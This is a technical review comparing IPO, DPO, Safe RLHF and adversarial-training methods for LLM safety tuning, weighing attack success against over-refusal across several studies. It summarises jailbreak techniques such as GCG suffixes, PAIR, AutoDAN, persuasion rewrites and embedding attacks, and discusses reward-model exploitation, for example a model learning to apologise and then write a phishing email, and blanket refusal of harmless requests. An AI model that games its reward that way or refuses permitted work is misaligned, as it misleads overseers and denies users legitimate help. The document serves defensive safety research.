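Over-optimisation happens when further training improves the training objective but makes the model's answers worse. In RLHF, the model learns to give answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. With IPO and DPO, it can instead fit the preference pairs in ways that harm its answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at a range of β values, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries. With all three losses, quality rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model. Some runs peaked before finishing the first pass through the data.

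IPO was less prone to this than the other two, and it usually ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β. This partly supports its inventors' claim that a squared loss regularises better. But a weaker setting would also lower the KL divergence, and the same β doesn't set the same strength for each method. The quality of IPO's summaries at a matched KL divergence is better evidence about the shape of the loss than its KL divergence at a matched β.

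A loss with a finite target can still over-optimise. The target limits the gap on the training pairs, but a developer can set it beyond the point where quality peaks. Even with a modest gap, likelihood displacement can shift probability to worse answers.

In safety tuning, over-optimisation is easy to miss because blanket refusals and nonsense both lower the attack success rate. The summarisation results show that IPO can over-optimise, but not at what gap a model starts to refuse harmless requests. Finding that gap would take a sweep of gap sizes that measures both successful attacks and wrongful refusals.

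### What an IPO baseline should report

A value of τ is not enough to reproduce an IPO baseline, because implementations differ in their formula for the target gap and in whether they sum or average log-probabilities over tokens. The published loss has a target of 1/(2τ), whereas the version f(z) = (z − 1)² has a target of 1/β, which is twice as large when β = τ. The older TRL manual also describes β as the reciprocal of the gap. Researchers can make a baseline easier to reproduce by reporting the target gap itself, whether it applies per response or per token, the typical lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, and the software version.

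They should also report the gap that training reached, measured on held-out safety pairs. A run that targets a gap of 500 but stops at 8 has more in common with a run that targets 8 than with one that reaches 500. They should report the change in each response's log-probability separately, because a gap of 50 could mean that refusals became more likely or only that the harmful answers in those pairs became less likely.

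TRL already logs most of this. Its manual defines the "reward" of a response as β · u(y), and the logged margin is the difference between the two rewards, or βh. When summed IPO reaches its target, the margin is 0.5 for any τ, because β is τ and τ · 1/(2τ) = ½. When averaged IPO reaches its target on 100-token responses, the margin is 50. Software that averages before it logs the margin would show 0.5 in both cases, so interpreting the margin requires knowing how the code computed it.

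Researchers should also estimate the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model, using responses sampled from the trained model. They should estimate it separately for harmful and harmless prompts, since a good safety method changes answers to harmful prompts much more than answers to harmless ones. In theory, summed IPO keeps the divergence at or below 1/τ. A higher value on prompts like those in training would show that training did not reach the optimum or that the assumptions behind the guarantee did not hold.

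Finally, a baseline should be a curve of attack success rate (ASR) against over-refusal rate. Researchers should train at several target gaps, tune the learning rate for each loss, and check the quality of the answers. They can then compare methods at the same over-refusal rate. In the Suan study, IPO had a higher ASR than DPO but far less over-refusal. Both results could lie on the same curve, in which case lowering IPO's τ would reproduce DPO's result. Suan had a lower ASR than IPO at a similar over-refusal rate, which is harder to attribute to the choice of τ, because changing τ alone would probably raise over-refusal as it lowered the ASR. To match Suan, IPO would need a better curve, perhaps from a different learning rate or from averaging.

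*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle more widely. Its framework covers DPO, IPO and several other methods, and lets researchers vary one design choice at a time, such as the objective or the number of responses per prompt. The two safety studies varied the loss but didn't report its strength. Their opposite rankings therefore don't show that IPO is inherently mild, since the same loss can change a model slightly or drastically depending on its target gap.

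## The case for RLHF: reward models, fresh samples and safety constraints

The Falcon and Suan studies disagree about losses that train on a fixed set of pairs, but a supporter of RLHF would object to the fixed set itself. In RLHF, a reward model can score responses that no labeller has seen, and the language model trains on its own current responses. Safe RLHF, a version built for safety tuning, also treats safety as a constraint rather than as one preference among many. Researchers have since added each of these features to IPO or a close relative, usually making the method more complex.

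### Scoring responses that nobody labelled

RLHF can penalise harmful responses that appear in no safety pair, such as the second phishing email, but only if the reward model scores them correctly. The RLHF optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/τ). With τ = 0.1, overrating a response by one point makes its odds about 22,000 times too high. If the reward model scores a response as a refusal because it opens with an apology, the language model can learn to apologise and then write the email. An error in one of IPO's win rates can't exceed 1, so it can distort the odds by a factor of at most about 22,000 at this τ, while reward errors have no such limit.

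A reward model can also fail by giving every response a similar score. If it rates the refusal only 0.1 points above the email, the best gap at τ = 0.1 is 1, which lowers compliance only from 90% to 77%. In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024) suspected this kind of failure when they compared IPO with reinforcement learning from a reward model.

In the first of two experiments, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on conversations and safety data, then trained copies with different methods. For DPO and IPO, they used 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. For MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning), they used PPO with rewards from ArmoRM, a public general-purpose reward model. The second experiment started from Zephyr-7B-beta, a Mistral model that its developers had already tuned for helpfulness, and used about 1,500 prompts that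 had drawn harmful answers from it.

HarmBench's classifier judged the responses to harmful prompts from four sets, one of which contains ALERT's ready-made attacks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measured helpfulness as a win rate.

| Training | Harmless responses, from Mistral | AlpacaEval, from Mistral | Harmless responses, from Zephyr | AlpacaEval, from Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr as released | – | – | 62.94% | 10.99 |
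| DPO | 39.71% | 14.71 | 74.39% | 13.07 |
| IPO | 89.76% | 13.15 | 72.82% | 13.07 |
| MORL | 64.88% | 10.83 | 65.02% | 13.07 |

IPO was safer than MORL by 25 points in the first experiment and 8 in the second. But IPO learned from the dataset's safety labels, whereas MORL relied on a reward model not trained for this task. Zhang and colleagues think the reward model scored good and bad responses too similarly to teach the model being tuned much, and they conclude that reinforcement learning needs a reward model trained on that model's own failures. The result is therefore stronger evidence against off-the-shelf reward models than against RLHF.

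In the table, IPO was 50 points safer than DPO in one experiment and slightly less safe in the other, although the same team ran both. The team used τ = 0.01 for every method, which gives IPO a target gap of 50, ten times the default in Hugging Face's library. The three AlpacaEval scores in the last column are identical, which is an unlikely coincidence, so they are only weak evidence that the methods were equally helpful.

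### Fresh samples and online IPO

A good reward model helps most when it scores what the model is writing now. Offline IPO never sees those responses, but nothing in the squared loss requires a fixed dataset. Calandriello and colleagues turned IPO into an online method as follows:

1. Train a preference model on human comparisons. It reads two responses together and estimates the probability p that people would prefer the first.
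2. For each prompt, sample two responses, y and y′, from the model under training.
3. Compute the IPO loss with y as the winner and again with y′ as the winner. Weight the two losses by p and 1 − p.
4. Update the model, then sample again from the new version.

With this weighting, a slight preference produces a small target gap. The preference model does the same job as a reward model but doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model.

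Offline IPO trains a model to beat a fixed opponent, μ. In online IPO the opponent is the model itself, so the optimum has to satisfy

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( p(y ≻ π)/τ ) / Z,

where p(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π. The model appears on both sides of the equation. Calandriello and colleagues interpret this as the solution of a game in which two players each choose a language model. A player's payoff is the chance of winning a comparison, minus τ times the KL divergence of its own model from the reference model, plus τ times the opponent's divergence. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another model. The team proved that the optimum of online IPO is the Nash equilibrium of this game, and that its average update points in the same direction as self-play, in which a model improves against a copy of itself.

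This links IPO to Nash-MD, an earlier reinforcement-learning method for finding the same kind of equilibrium. Nash-MD compares the model's responses with those from a blend of the model and the reference model, proportional to π^(1−β) · π_ref^β. Here β sets the blend and is unrelated to DPO's regularisation weight. IPO-MD keeps the IPO loss but draws both responses from that blend. At β = 0 it is online IPO, and at β = 1 the model trains only on responses from the reference model. For any β, IPO-MD and Nash-MD have the same solution. IPO-MD adjusts the probabilities of both responses in each update, while Nash-MD adjusts only one, so IPO-MD may learn more from each comparison.

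The team tested these methods on summarising news articles, using a 770-million-parameter model. The preference and reward models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on about 93,000 comparisons. PaLM 2, a Google language model, then chose the better summary in each pair.

| Online method | Win rate against RL with a reward model | Win rate against online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 79.1% | 60.8% |
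| IPO-MD | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 48.0% |
| DPO | 72.7% | – |

Online IPO and IPO-MD performed too similarly to rank, and both beat every other method. Their margin over reinforcement learning (RL) probably overstates their advantage. The team chose the RL model from runs of 10,000 steps by comparing it with the starting model. They chose the settings and checkpoints of the other methods from runs of up to 30,000 steps, by how often they beat that RL model. The final comparisons used different prompts, but the other methods had still had more training and been selected for beating the RL model. The RL baseline also used a plain policy-gradient method, not PPO.

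Online training clearly beat offline training in the same study, for both IPO and DPO. Calandriello and colleagues caution that the task suited online methods, because the starting model could already write good summaries. A model that hardly ever refuses lacks this advantage. If it complies with a harmful request 99.9% of the time, only 0.2% of sampled pairs will contain one refusal and one harmful answer. At 90% compliance the share is 18%, and at 1% it falls to 2%. The other pairs contain two refusals or two harmful answers, so they teach the model little about when to refuse. RLHF also trains on the model's own samples, so it gets little training signal from rare responses.

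Fresh samples don't remove IPO's limit on how far training can reduce harm, either. In the simple case where people care only whether a response refuses or complies, the odds of compliance still fall by a factor of e^(1/(2τ)) at the optimum, whether the opponent is μ, the model itself or the blend in IPO-MD. The best τ for online IPO on summaries was 1, which would make this factor only 1.6, so safety training would need a much smaller τ.

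Online IPO answers the argument about unlisted responses, because the second phishing email would appear among the samples and lose to any refusal sampled with it. But the developer has to train a second model and sample throughout training, both of which IPO originally avoided. The team's online runs used twice as many chips as the offline ones. Fresh responses to old prompts also don't cover new jailbreaks unless something generates new prompts, as the attacker model does in the game-based method mentioned earlier.

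### Safety as a limit: how Safe RLHF works

Ordinary preference training combines helpfulness and safety in one label, so a developer who mixes helpfulness pairs with safety pairs can only hope the mixture gives the right balance. In the Mistral experiment, DPO on mixed data gave harmless answers only 39.71% of the time. DPO on the safety pairs alone raised that to 96.91%, but its AlpacaEval score was 4.34, compared with 14.71 for the mixed data.

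Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the two goals apart. Labellers judge separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful, and they mark each response as safe or unsafe. Developers then fit two models. The reward model r learns from the helpfulness comparisons. The cost model c learns from the harm comparisons in the same way, so a more harmful response gets a higher cost. Comparisons determine only differences in cost, so the safe and unsafe labels are needed to fix the zero point. Positive costs mean unsafe. The aim is then to

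maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), while keeping the average of c(x, y) at or below a threshold.

To solve this, the developer introduces a Lagrange multiplier, λ ≥ 0, which sets how heavily harm is penalised. Reinforcement learning uses r − λc as the reward. After each round of updates, the developer measures the average cost of the model's responses and raises λ if it is above the threshold or lowers λ if it is below. In its simplest form, the adjustment subtracts the threshold from the average cost, multiplies the difference by a small step size and adds the result to λ, with zero as the minimum.

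Suppose the refusal to the password request has a reward of 0 and a cost of −4, and the phishing email has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4. With β = 0.1, the best log-ratio gap in favour of the refusal is the difference between their combined scores, divided by β.

| λ | Combined score, refusal | Combined score, email | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | −30 |
| 0.375 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
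| 1 | 4 | −1 | 50 |

Without a penalty for harm, training would favour the email. As λ rises, the refusal overtakes it, and the gap keeps growing for as long as the average cost stays too high. This is an advantage over IPO, where the developer must guess in advance which τ will produce a large enough gap. The multiplier also does not favour refusing harmless requests. If a recipe and a refusal to give it both have a cost of −4, the recipe keeps its lead in reward at any λ. Over-refusal should then occur only where the cost model mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one.

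However, the limit applies to an average, so a model can meet it and still give some harmful responses. With a threshold of 0, the costs in this example would allow the model to write the phishing email half of the time. Developers can choose a stricter threshold. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* lists a threshold of −3 for Beaver-v3, a released model trained with Safe RLHF, which would still allow the email 12.5% of the time. Since the average covers prompts as well as responses, very safe answers to ordinary questions can also offset dangerous answers to a few others. Once the average meets the threshold, λ stops rising, and training no longer pushes the model to reduce harm further.

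### A constrained version of IPO

The same work introduces primal-dual identity preference optimisation (PD-IPO), which adds the multiplier to IPO. It replaces the reward with the win rate a_r(y), the chance that people find response y more helpful than one from the reference model, and the cost with the win rate a_c(y), the chance that they find y more harmful. PD-IPO maximises the average of a_r minus the KL penalty, while keeping the average of a_c at or below a limit κ.

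For a given λ, the best gap between two responses is

h*(y, y′) = [ a_r(y) − a_r(y′) − λ( a_c(y) − a_c(y′) ) ] / β.

Training has two stages. The first uses standard IPO to train a model only for helpfulness, and this model's log-ratio gaps already contain the a_r terms. The second uses a squared loss to train another model so that its gaps differ from the first model's by λ/β times the difference in a_c. The method then estimates how harmful the new model is, adjusts λ and repeats the second stage.

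Because both win rates lie between 0 and 1, the gap between two responses can't exceed (1 + λ)/β. At β = 0.1, the limit is 10 for λ = 0, as in ordinary IPO, and 20 for λ = 1. The objective remains bounded, but the bound can rise when the model is too harmful. If harmful answers always won on helpfulness, refusals would gain nothing until λ passed 1, because until then the two differences in win rate would cancel or favour compliance.

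The limit κ is harder to interpret than a limit on cost, because a_c measures harm relative to the reference model. Suppose again that people care only whether a response refuses or complies. If the reference model complies with harmful requests 90% of the time, a limit of 0.4, the value used in the language-model experiments, allows the trained model to comply up to 70% of the time. If the reference model complies only 10% of the time, no model can meet the same limit, because even one that always refuses averages 0.45.

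PD-IPO comes with a guarantee that ordinary IPO lacks. With high probability, the result comes close to the best model that respects the limit and exceeds the limit only slightly. Both errors shrink as the developer adds training rounds, comparisons and samples. The proof assumes:

- a finite list of prompts and responses, with repeated comparisons for every one of them;
- an exact solution to the training problem in every round;
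- at least one model that meets the limit with room to spare.

The guarantee covers a random mixture of the models from all the rounds, on prompts like those in training. Its error terms grow with the largest factor by which any of those models raises a response's probability. The proof caps that factor at exp((1 + λ_max)/β), where λ_max is the largest multiplier allowed. With the language-model settings of β = 0.1 and λ_max = 4, the cap is e^50, about 5 × 10^21. The guarantee is useful only if the actual factor is far smaller. An online version removes the dependence on this factor, but its designers tested it only in a simulation with 30 prompts and 10 possible responses.

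For language models, they also averaged log-probabilities over each response's tokens, so the bounds above don't hold directly for the model that generates the text.

The reported results are strong. The team trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and scored their answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. The safety score is the negative of the average cost. PD-DPO is the team's DPO counterpart to PD-IPO, and PeCAN is an earlier constrained method.

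| Training | Llama safety | Llama helpfulness | Qwen safety | Qwen helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.9 | −5.3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| PeCAN | 0.5 | −5.0 | 3.5 | −0.3 |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 5.7 | −3.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| SafeDPO | 13.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| PD-IPO, λ = 0.75 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

PD-IPO was the safest method on both models, by a very large margin on Qwen, and it also had the highest helpfulness scores of any method in the table. But the team used the same learning rate, 10^−6, for all the compared methods on these two models. They had run PeCAN at 5 × 10^−4 on an earlier model, a rate 500 times higher, and here it barely moved from its starting point, so at least PeCAN was probably undertrained. The team didn't retrain Safe RLHF on these models because of the cost, so the table can't show whether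 PD-IPO beats it. They didn't test jailbreaks either.

### Safety labels inside the target

Bi-factorial preference optimisation (BFPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, is simpler. It keeps a single squared loss and changes the target for each pair according to the safety labels. Let y_w be the more helpful response and y_l the less helpful one, and let s be 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one. The loss is

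L_BFPO = average of ( h − [ (3/2)s_w − (1/2)s_l − α ]/τ )².

With the team's settings, α = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, there are four possible targets:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target gap in favour of the more helpful one |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmful | 100 |
| Safe | Safe | 50 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −50 |
| Harmful | Safe | −100 |

IPO would aim for a margin of 50 on every pair. BFPO aims for twice that when only one response is safe. When both are harmful, it favours the less helpful one, on the reasoning that vague instructions for a crime do less damage than good ones.

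Zhang and colleagues proved that this loss has the same optimum as RLHF with a reward that multiplies a safety term by a helpfulness term. This reward sets a fixed trade-off between the two terms instead of a constraint, so no Lagrange multiplier rises when the model is still too harmful. The theorem doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

The constant α can determine whether the loss favours a refusal over a harmful answer. If the harmful answer always wins on helpfulness and the refusal always loses, the best gap in favour of the refusal is (0.5 + 2α − E)/τ, where E is the share of sampled responses that are safe. At α = 0.5 this is always positive. At α = 0 it turns negative once more than half of the samples are safe, because the refusal then loses so many comparisons to helpful safe answers that the harmful answer ranks above it. In practice, setting α to 0 only lowered the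 share of harmless responses from 95.24% to 92.87%, presumably because such extreme cases are rare.

In the Mistral experiment, BFPO scored 95.24% and IPO scored 89.76%, with about the same helpfulness. Starting from Zephyr, BFPO scored 88.79% and IPO scored 72.82%. The gap nearly disappeared when training updated small added layers instead of part of the model itself, with BFPO at 94.73% and IPO at 93.97%. Both then had much lower AlpacaEval scores, 7.77 for BFPO and 6.14 for IPO.

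The team also varied τ for BFPO. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the share of harmless responses to 81.45%, and raising it to 1 cut the share to 77.52%. BFPO differs from IPO but has the same kind of loss, and the smaller targets that come with a higher τ made it less safe. This supports the view that the size of the target gap explains much of the disagreement over IPO.

### Safe RLHF against direct methods

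In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison between Safe RLHF and training directly on pairs, though they use DPO, not IPO. They object that Safe RLHF's limit on average cost allows some harmful answers. They start instead from a strict rule that gives every unsafe response a probability of zero, as if its reward were minus infinity.

In practice, SafeDPO is DPO with relabelled data. If the more helpful response in a pair is safe, the pair stays as it is. If only the less helpful response is safe, SafeDPO swaps the labels so that the safe response is preferred. It drops pairs with two unsafe responses. An optional margin, Δ, strengthens the preference for the safe response in pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

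SafeDPO relies on DPO's tendency to drive the losing response's probability to zero, which IPO was designed to prevent. This is overfitting when the label is noisy, but it is the right result when the response is dangerous. Kim and colleagues state that their recipe and its guarantees extend to other losses, and they leave an IPO version to future work. However, the guarantees can't carry over to IPO unchanged. If the IPO loss has the form (βh − 1)², adding the margin Δ moves its minimum to a finite gap, h = (1 + Δ)/β. Unsafe responses therefore keep some probability, and the optimum depends on Δ, unlike in SafeDPO.

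The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on PKU-SafeRLHF with several methods, including their own run of Safe RLHF with PPO. Every method began from the same starting point. They tested the resulting models on XSTest's 250 harmless and 200 unsafe prompts, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

| Training | Over-refusal on harmless prompts | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
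| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO stopped every harmful answer but refused 31 of the harmless prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. The two methods balance safety and over-refusal differently, and these results don't show that either is better.

The comparison with plain DPO is less favourable to RLHF. Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model, a multiplier and continual sampling, yet on this test it gave only six more harmless answers and two fewer wrongful refusals than DPO trained on harmlessness labels. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The choice of labels mattered far more, since the same DPO loss scored 14.5% with helpfulness labels and 81.5% with harmlessness labels.

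Human raters also found little between the two safety methods. Five annotators judged two responses from each model to 100 test questions.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

The annotators found both safety-trained models much less helpful than the starting model, which answered more of the harmful questions. GPT-4 had rated SafeDPO the most helpful, and Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 rates answers as more helpful when they are safe. GPT-4 also judged every SafeDPO response on the full test set harmless, which seems lenient compared with the human score of 0.943.

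None of these tests used jailbreaks, and their link to IPO is indirect. Safe RLHF and DPO on harmlessness labels came out about equal, but that result would apply to IPO only if IPO and DPO were equally safe, and studies comparing the two have produced conflicting results on which is safer. The Mistral experiment does compare IPO with reward-based training, and its prompts include some attacks. However, those attacks were fixed in advance, and the reward model was poorly suited to the task. The summarisation experiment compares the losses most fairly, since all the methods were online, but it didn't test refusals. Together these results weaken the claim that RLHF is safer simply because it uses a reward model. They don't establish that IPO would resist jailbreaks as well as RLHF with a purpose-built safety reward.

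RLHF baselines in academic papers also tend to be simpler than what developers build. Zhang and colleagues describe how Meta trained Llama 2, a 2023 model, with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The safety score determined the reward if the prompt was tagged unsafe or the response scored below 0.15 for safety, and otherwise the helpfulness score did. Meta also searched for harmful responses from the model it was training and repeated the process over several rounds. A later method, rule-based rewards, learns how to weight several separate rewards. MORL used one public reward model, without a search for harmful responses or any of these other features.

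IPO's lead was much smaller when Zhang and colleagues tested two models from more thorough pipelines, Llama 2 and Beaver. On a combined measure that also includes multiple-choice tests of bias, ethics and toxicity, Llama 2 scored 71.80% and Beaver 73.80%, compared with 61.71% for MORL, 74.09% for IPO and 77.16% for BFPO. The models had different base models and training data, so the ranking is weak evidence about the methods, but it suggests that most of IPO's lead over MORL came from MORL being a weak baseline.

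## The case for training on attacks: adversarial versions of IPO

The comparisons so far varied the loss or the source of the preference scores, but some researchers think both matter less than whether the model is exposed to attacks during training. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of this view in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. They trained two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-Mini, with ordinary IPO on HarmBench's harmful requests, pairing a harmful answer with the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that". They then attacked each model with suffixes optimised with GCG.

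IPO made almost no difference. GCG's success rate went from 70% to 67.5% on Gemma and from 25% to 27.5% on Phi-3. The test used 40 requests, so each change is one request. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a loss that only lowers the probability of the harmful answer, did no better.

This seems to contradict the Falcon study, in which only 0.07% of attacks succeeded after IPO. But the Falcon attacks were ready-made prompts, whereas GCG searches for weaknesses in the particular model under attack.

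A weak IPO setting could also explain the result. The paper gives no separate settings for these runs, but its adversarial version of IPO used a target gap of at most 2, which multiplies the odds of refusing by about 7, and still worked.

### CAPO: IPO with attacked embeddings

A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. An attack on text must search over whole tokens, which is slow. An attack on the embeddings can move each vector slightly in any direction, and the model's gradients give the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely. The altered vectors usually match no real text, so a user couldn't type them, but a developer can find them with little computation during training.

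Xhonneux and colleagues built continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) on this idea. Each training step has an inner part that attacks the model and an outer part that trains it:

1. Take a harmful request x, a refusal y_w and a harmful answer y_l.
2. Add a small vector to each token's embedding. Adjust these vectors, together written δ, ten times in the direction that raises π(y_l | x + δ), and keep each one shorter than a limit ε.
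3. Hold δ fixed and update the model with the IPO loss ( h_adv − 1/(2τ) )², where

h_adv = log( π(y_w | x + δ) / π(y_l | x + δ) ) − log( π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ).

The next step computes a new δ, because the model has changed.

The reference model receives the request without the attack, which makes the training target much stricter. Suppose every response either refuses or complies, and the reference model complies with the plain request 10% of the time but with the attacked one 99% of the time. If the target is 2 above the reference model's log-odds of refusing the plain request, the trained model complies under attack 1.5% of the time. If the reference model received the attacked request too, the same gap would leave compliance at 93%. E-DPO similarly benefits from giving the reference model a safer version of the prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues also had a practical reason for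 leaving out the attack, because adding it to the reference model's input made training unstable in their DPO version.

CAPO needs far less compute than R2D2, an earlier method from the HarmBench team that runs GCG during training. Computing one attack takes 2,570 passes through the model for R2D2 and 20 for CAPO. A full R2D2 run takes about 300 times as many passes as a CAPO run. On one GPU, an update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAPO.

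### Training without ordinary conversations

R2D2 raises the log-probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer. Xhonneux and colleagues used a similar loss in a second method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), which attacks embeddings as CAPO does. Such a loss does not reward answering harmless requests, so a model can score well by refusing everything. Both methods therefore mix in ordinary conversations, known as utility data. CAT used seven of these examples for every harmful one and also needed cut-offs that weaken each part of the loss once that part is low enough.

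CAPO uses no utility data. Xhonneux and colleagues say the trained model does not collapse into constant refusal because the IPO loss implicitly limits its KL divergence from the original model.

IPO's formal guarantee doesn't support that claim for CAPO. CAPO trains only on harmful requests, so its loss places no direct limit on answers to harmless ones. The loss also compares the two models on different inputs, which IPO's derivation doesn't allow for. A small target gap probably limits side effects, but only tests on harmless requests can confirm this.

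### CAPO's results on Gemma and Phi-3

The next table gives the results for both methods. The AutoDAN attack evolves readable jailbreaks, and the in-context attack is a many-shot attack with 64 examples. The refusal results are for 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story".

| Measure | Gemma, before | Gemma, CAPO | Gemma, CAT | Phi-3, before | Phi-3, CAPO | Phi-3, CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
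| ASR, GCG | 70% | 17.5% | 5% | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| ASR, AutoDAN | 12.5% | 5% | 5% | 12.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| ASR, PAIR | 27.5% | 12.5% | 15% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| ASR, in-context attack | 42% | 0% | 0% | 85% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 10% | 35% |
| MT-Bench | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

When training included attacks, GCG succeeded on 7 of Gemma's 40 requests instead of 28, and on none of Phi-3's instead of 10. Ordinary IPO had changed each count by one. This is good evidence that the attacks, not the IPO loss, produced the resistance to suffixes. But the models trained without attacks were tested only against GCG, so their results don't show how ordinary IPO would have done against PAIR or the in-context attack.

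Models trained against altered embeddings also became more resistant to attacks in real text, including PAIR's rewritten requests. The improvement is clear for Phi-3, where PAIR's successes fell from 16 to none. On Gemma they fell from 11 to 5, which could be chance. The in-context attack still succeeded 17.5% of the time against Phi-3, although the paper describes that model as fully robust to every attack in the study.

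This came with a drop in general quality for both models. Gemma's MT-Bench score fell by about a fifth, and Phi-3 refused four harmless requests instead of one.

CAPO and CAT use different losses, and neither was consistently safer. The largest difference was on Phi-3, where PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against CAT and never against CAPO. The two runs also differed in their utility data, training length and, according to the tables of settings, the size of the attack, so the loss may not explain that difference.

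Reducing CAPO's inner steps from ten to one saved compute and, surprisingly, made it more effective against GCG on Gemma. The one-step version cut the attack's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the full version.

The paper contains several slips that matter to anyone repeating the work:

- The printed CAPO loss has a minus sign in front of the squared error, so minimising it would push the gap away from its target. The sign is correct for the DPO version and probably came from there.
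- The table of settings gives τ (written β) as 0.25 for both models. The text gives 0.5 for Phi-3 and a placeholder, "X", for Mistral. Phi-3's target gap was therefore either 2 or 1.
- The main text associates a larger ε with more robustness and less general ability, and the appendix reports the reverse.
- One results row labels a Zephyr model as CAPO, but the text discusses it as CAT, and the settings list no CAPO run for Zephyr. The row also reports that the model answered 99% of the harmless requests, which is impossible with 40 requests.

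The two accounts of τ agree if a high loss for the attacker means a robust model. As τ rose to 0.5, GCG's loss on Gemma fell from 6.1 to 0.8, while the model's MMLU score rose from 25%, the level of guessing, to 38%. So even when attacks were part of the training, a larger target gap (a smaller τ) made the model harder to attack but less capable.

### Why attacks on embeddings help against text

Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would give with only four models, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule.

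Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, looked for a mathematical explanation. They studied a simplified transformer without the usual non-linear steps. Its prompt contains N worked examples of a linear relationship, and it has to predict the answer to a new question. The attacker may change the last M examples by up to ρ each, which stands in for a jailbreak suffix. Training instead perturbs the embeddings by up to ε. Fu and Wang proved that the expected error under attack is at most of the order of

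(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσ_i⁴ / ( σ_min⁴ + ε⁴ ) + a constant.

The σ_i are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If the singular values stay the same, a larger ε during training lowers the bound on the error from attacks on the input. But training also sets the embedding matrix, so the singular values can change with ε. The bound applies to predicting a number with squared error, not to choosing between refusing and complying, so it supports CAPO only by analogy.

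Their experiments are more directly useful. They trained six models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters using CAT and tested them on 100 harmful requests, with five attempts for each jailbreak prompt. Averaged over the models, GCG's success rate fell from 54% to 14% and PAIR's from 42% to 10%, so the benefit isn't limited to the two models in the CAPO experiments. But the models' average win rate on AlpacaEval also fell, from 83% to 47%, and Mistral's fell from 91% to 16%, even though CAT trains on utility data.

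Fu and Wang proposed adding a penalty that evens out the singular values. On average, attack rates and helpfulness stayed close to CAT's, but helpfulness rose sharply on Vicuna and Mistral and fell sharply on Llama 3.1. They also weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.1 in their version and 0.5 in CAT, so the lower weight could account for some of the gains.

### Which attacks the training covers

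Perturbing the embeddings of a plain request produces training inputs that stay close to its wording, while a persuasive rewrite can be much further away. *MixAT* (2025) combines the two by first rewriting the request with PAP, a set of persuasion strategies, and then perturbing the embeddings of the rewritten version. A variant called DualAT uses both kinds of attack but never on the same prompt.

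The MixAT paper tested these methods on Zephyr-7B with seven kinds of prompt, including the direct request, and counted how many requests succeeded with at least one kind. The last column is the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | At least one of seven | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 1.2% |
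| R2D2 | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 45% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| CAT, as released | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% | 49.2% |
| PAP rewrites only | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 6.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.8% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% | 26.0% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 43.6% |

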